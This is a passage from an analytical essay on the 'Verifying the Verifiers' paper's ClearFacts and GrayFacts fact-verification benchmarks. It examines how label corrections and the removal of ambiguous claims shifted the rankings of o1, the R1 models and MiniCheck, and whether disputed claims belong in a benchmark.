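| o1 | 72.7 (3) | about 79 | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | about 77 | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | about 76 | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

OpenAI's o1 gained 12.7 points. MiniCheck gained 7.8 but fell from second place to fifth. The researchers attribute the changes to both ambiguity and annotation errors but don't report how much each contributed.

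The middle column separates the two effects. The published GrayFacts scores and how often each verifier answered "attributable" imply that o1 matched the original label on 15 of the 159 ambiguous claims and MiniCheck on 60. Removing the ambiguous claims from the full set gives each verifier's score with the other labels unchanged. This estimate could be off by about a point because it treats macro-F1 as accuracy, though the two are nearly the same when the labels are balanced.

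The paper's breakdown by source dataset supports the same conclusion, apparently by accident. Before refinement, o1's scores on the four groups of datasets were 77.3, 75.0, 79.5 and 93.3, which can't average to 72.7 because all four are higher. They would make sense if they had been calculated after the ambiguous claims were removed but before the labels were corrected. Weighted by group size, the scores average about 78 for o1 and 77 for MiniCheck, close to the estimates in the table.

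About half of o1's gain seems to come from removing ambiguous claims and the other half from correcting labels. Removal alone would move MiniCheck from second place to about third, and the corrections account for the rest of its fall. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) also found that correcting label errors in factual-consistency datasets considerably raised language models' scores.

Chance also matters when scores are this close. MiniCheck led o1 by 0.7 points at first, but the standard error of each score is about one point. On ClearFacts, MiniCheck trails R1-Llama by 0.5 points and is tied with Qwen 2.5 32B, which the paper ranks sixth.

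### Why o1 scored 9.4 on GrayFacts

A macro-F1 of 9.4 on a two-label task is far worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that datasets differ in how they label ambiguous claims, but their selection method also makes low scores likely. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the four models' predictions differed from its gold label. The predictions of any similar verifier will differ from many of the same labels.

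The published scores imply that the gold label was "not attributable" for 139 of the 159 GrayFacts claims, while o1 gave that label to 14% of them. A verifier that always answered "not attributable" would have a macro-F1 of about 47, higher than any verifier in the comparison. MiniCheck may rank first only because it is stricter, since it labeled 44% of the claims "not attributable".

The prompt contributed to o1's leniency because it allowed the model to accept claims that the document "strongly implied" but did not explicitly support. When the researchers tested a prompt that required support for every piece of information and included nine worked examples, the share of GrayFacts claims that o1 labeled attributable fell from 86% to 60%. Some of these claims may therefore be fairly clear under either rule and appear ambiguous only because the gold labels and the first prompt followed different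 rules.

The same leniency may have influenced the corrections. Of the 117 changed labels, 79 must have gone from "not attributable" to "attributable" and 38 the other way, according to the same calculation. Together with the removals, this reduced the "not attributable" claims from 873 to 693 and raised the "attributable" ones from 876 to 897. (The paper prints starting totals of 869 and 872, but its rows add up to the higher numbers.)

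The annotators saw the model's reasoning before judging it, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. As with the post-edited labels at TREC, they may have been reluctant to overrule a plausible answer. That would favor large language models over MiniCheck, which gained less from the corrections than o1 did. But MiniCheck may also have gained less because it is a weaker verifier. Labels from annotators who saw no model's answer could settle this.

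ClearFacts also has doubtful labels. If all four models agreed with a wrong gold label, the claim was included without inspection; CAAFC has the same gap. ClearFacts also includes, without inspection, about 350 claims where a model disagreed with the gold label but GPT-4o-mini found fault with the model's reasoning.

The researchers caution against applying their figure of 16% ambiguous or mislabeled claims to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and balanced the data and didn't inspect every claim. The rate in the unfiltered data could well be higher, since the first filter was meant to remove ambiguous claims.

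Other researchers now test new systems on ClearFacts. In *TriQua* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B scored 87.6 with a few worked examples, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.2. In the original paper, o1 scored highest, with 88.7 using worked examples. The prompts probably differ, so these scores don't show that progress has stopped. But if scores stay below 90 as models improve, researchers should check whether the remaining errors are in the labels.

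### Should a benchmark keep disputed claims?

The best argument for removing disputed claims is that they can't be scored fairly with only two labels. If reasonable people disagree on whether Paddy Power apologized, the gold label mostly depends on who annotated the claim, and a verifier gains or loses a point based on whether it matches that person's view. Strong verifiers also agree less often on such claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same answer on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

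The same problem arises outside fact-checking. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators on text-labeling tasks. The models agreed with a third annotator about 89% of the time when the other two annotators agreed with each other, and about 66% of the time when they didn't. Counting every disagreement with the third annotator as a model error would make the models look worse than they are.

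Removing such claims should make a ranking more stable, because it would depend less on each dataset's conventions. *Verifying the Verifiers* shows that the ranking changed, but not that the new one is more stable. The researchers consider the new ranking more plausible partly because o1 and the R1 models are larger and more capable than MiniCheck. But a benchmark is supposed to test whether larger, more capable models are better verifiers. Repeating the process with different filter models and annotators would be a better test of stability.

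The main argument against removal is that such claims are common in practice. In AmbiFC, 80% of the passages in which any annotator found evidence belong to the uncertain subset. A benchmark that excluded them would be a poor test of how a verifier handles the questions people ask. Someone who wants a pet skunk needs to know that the answer depends on where they live, and a verifier that confidently answers "refuted" could get them into trouble.

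Soft labels don't provide that explanation either. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos object that they are hard to interpret, and propose rewriting the claim instead. For example, "The king of Cambodia does have power" is rewritten to say that he has no political power but has had influence. In their human evaluation, the best model's rewrites resolved the ambiguity 72% of the time. A rewrite is more useful to a reader than a list of percentages, but harder to score because a claim can have several good rewrites.

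Soft labels also lose information when annotators have to pick one answer. If three of five people choose "supported" and two choose "neutral", the two groups may firmly disagree, or all five people may consider both answers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, which would distinguish these cases.

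I would remove disputed claims from the main score when comparing two-label verifiers, but publish them with the annotators' votes. Researchers could report accuracy on the agreed claims and a distribution score on the disputed ones. GrayFacts makes the removed claims available, but it still scores each one against a single original label. Collecting five independent votes on each of the 159 claims would take roughly 53 hours at the paper's rate of about four minutes per claim. The votes would show whether o1's many "attributable" answers are mistakes or a reading most people share.
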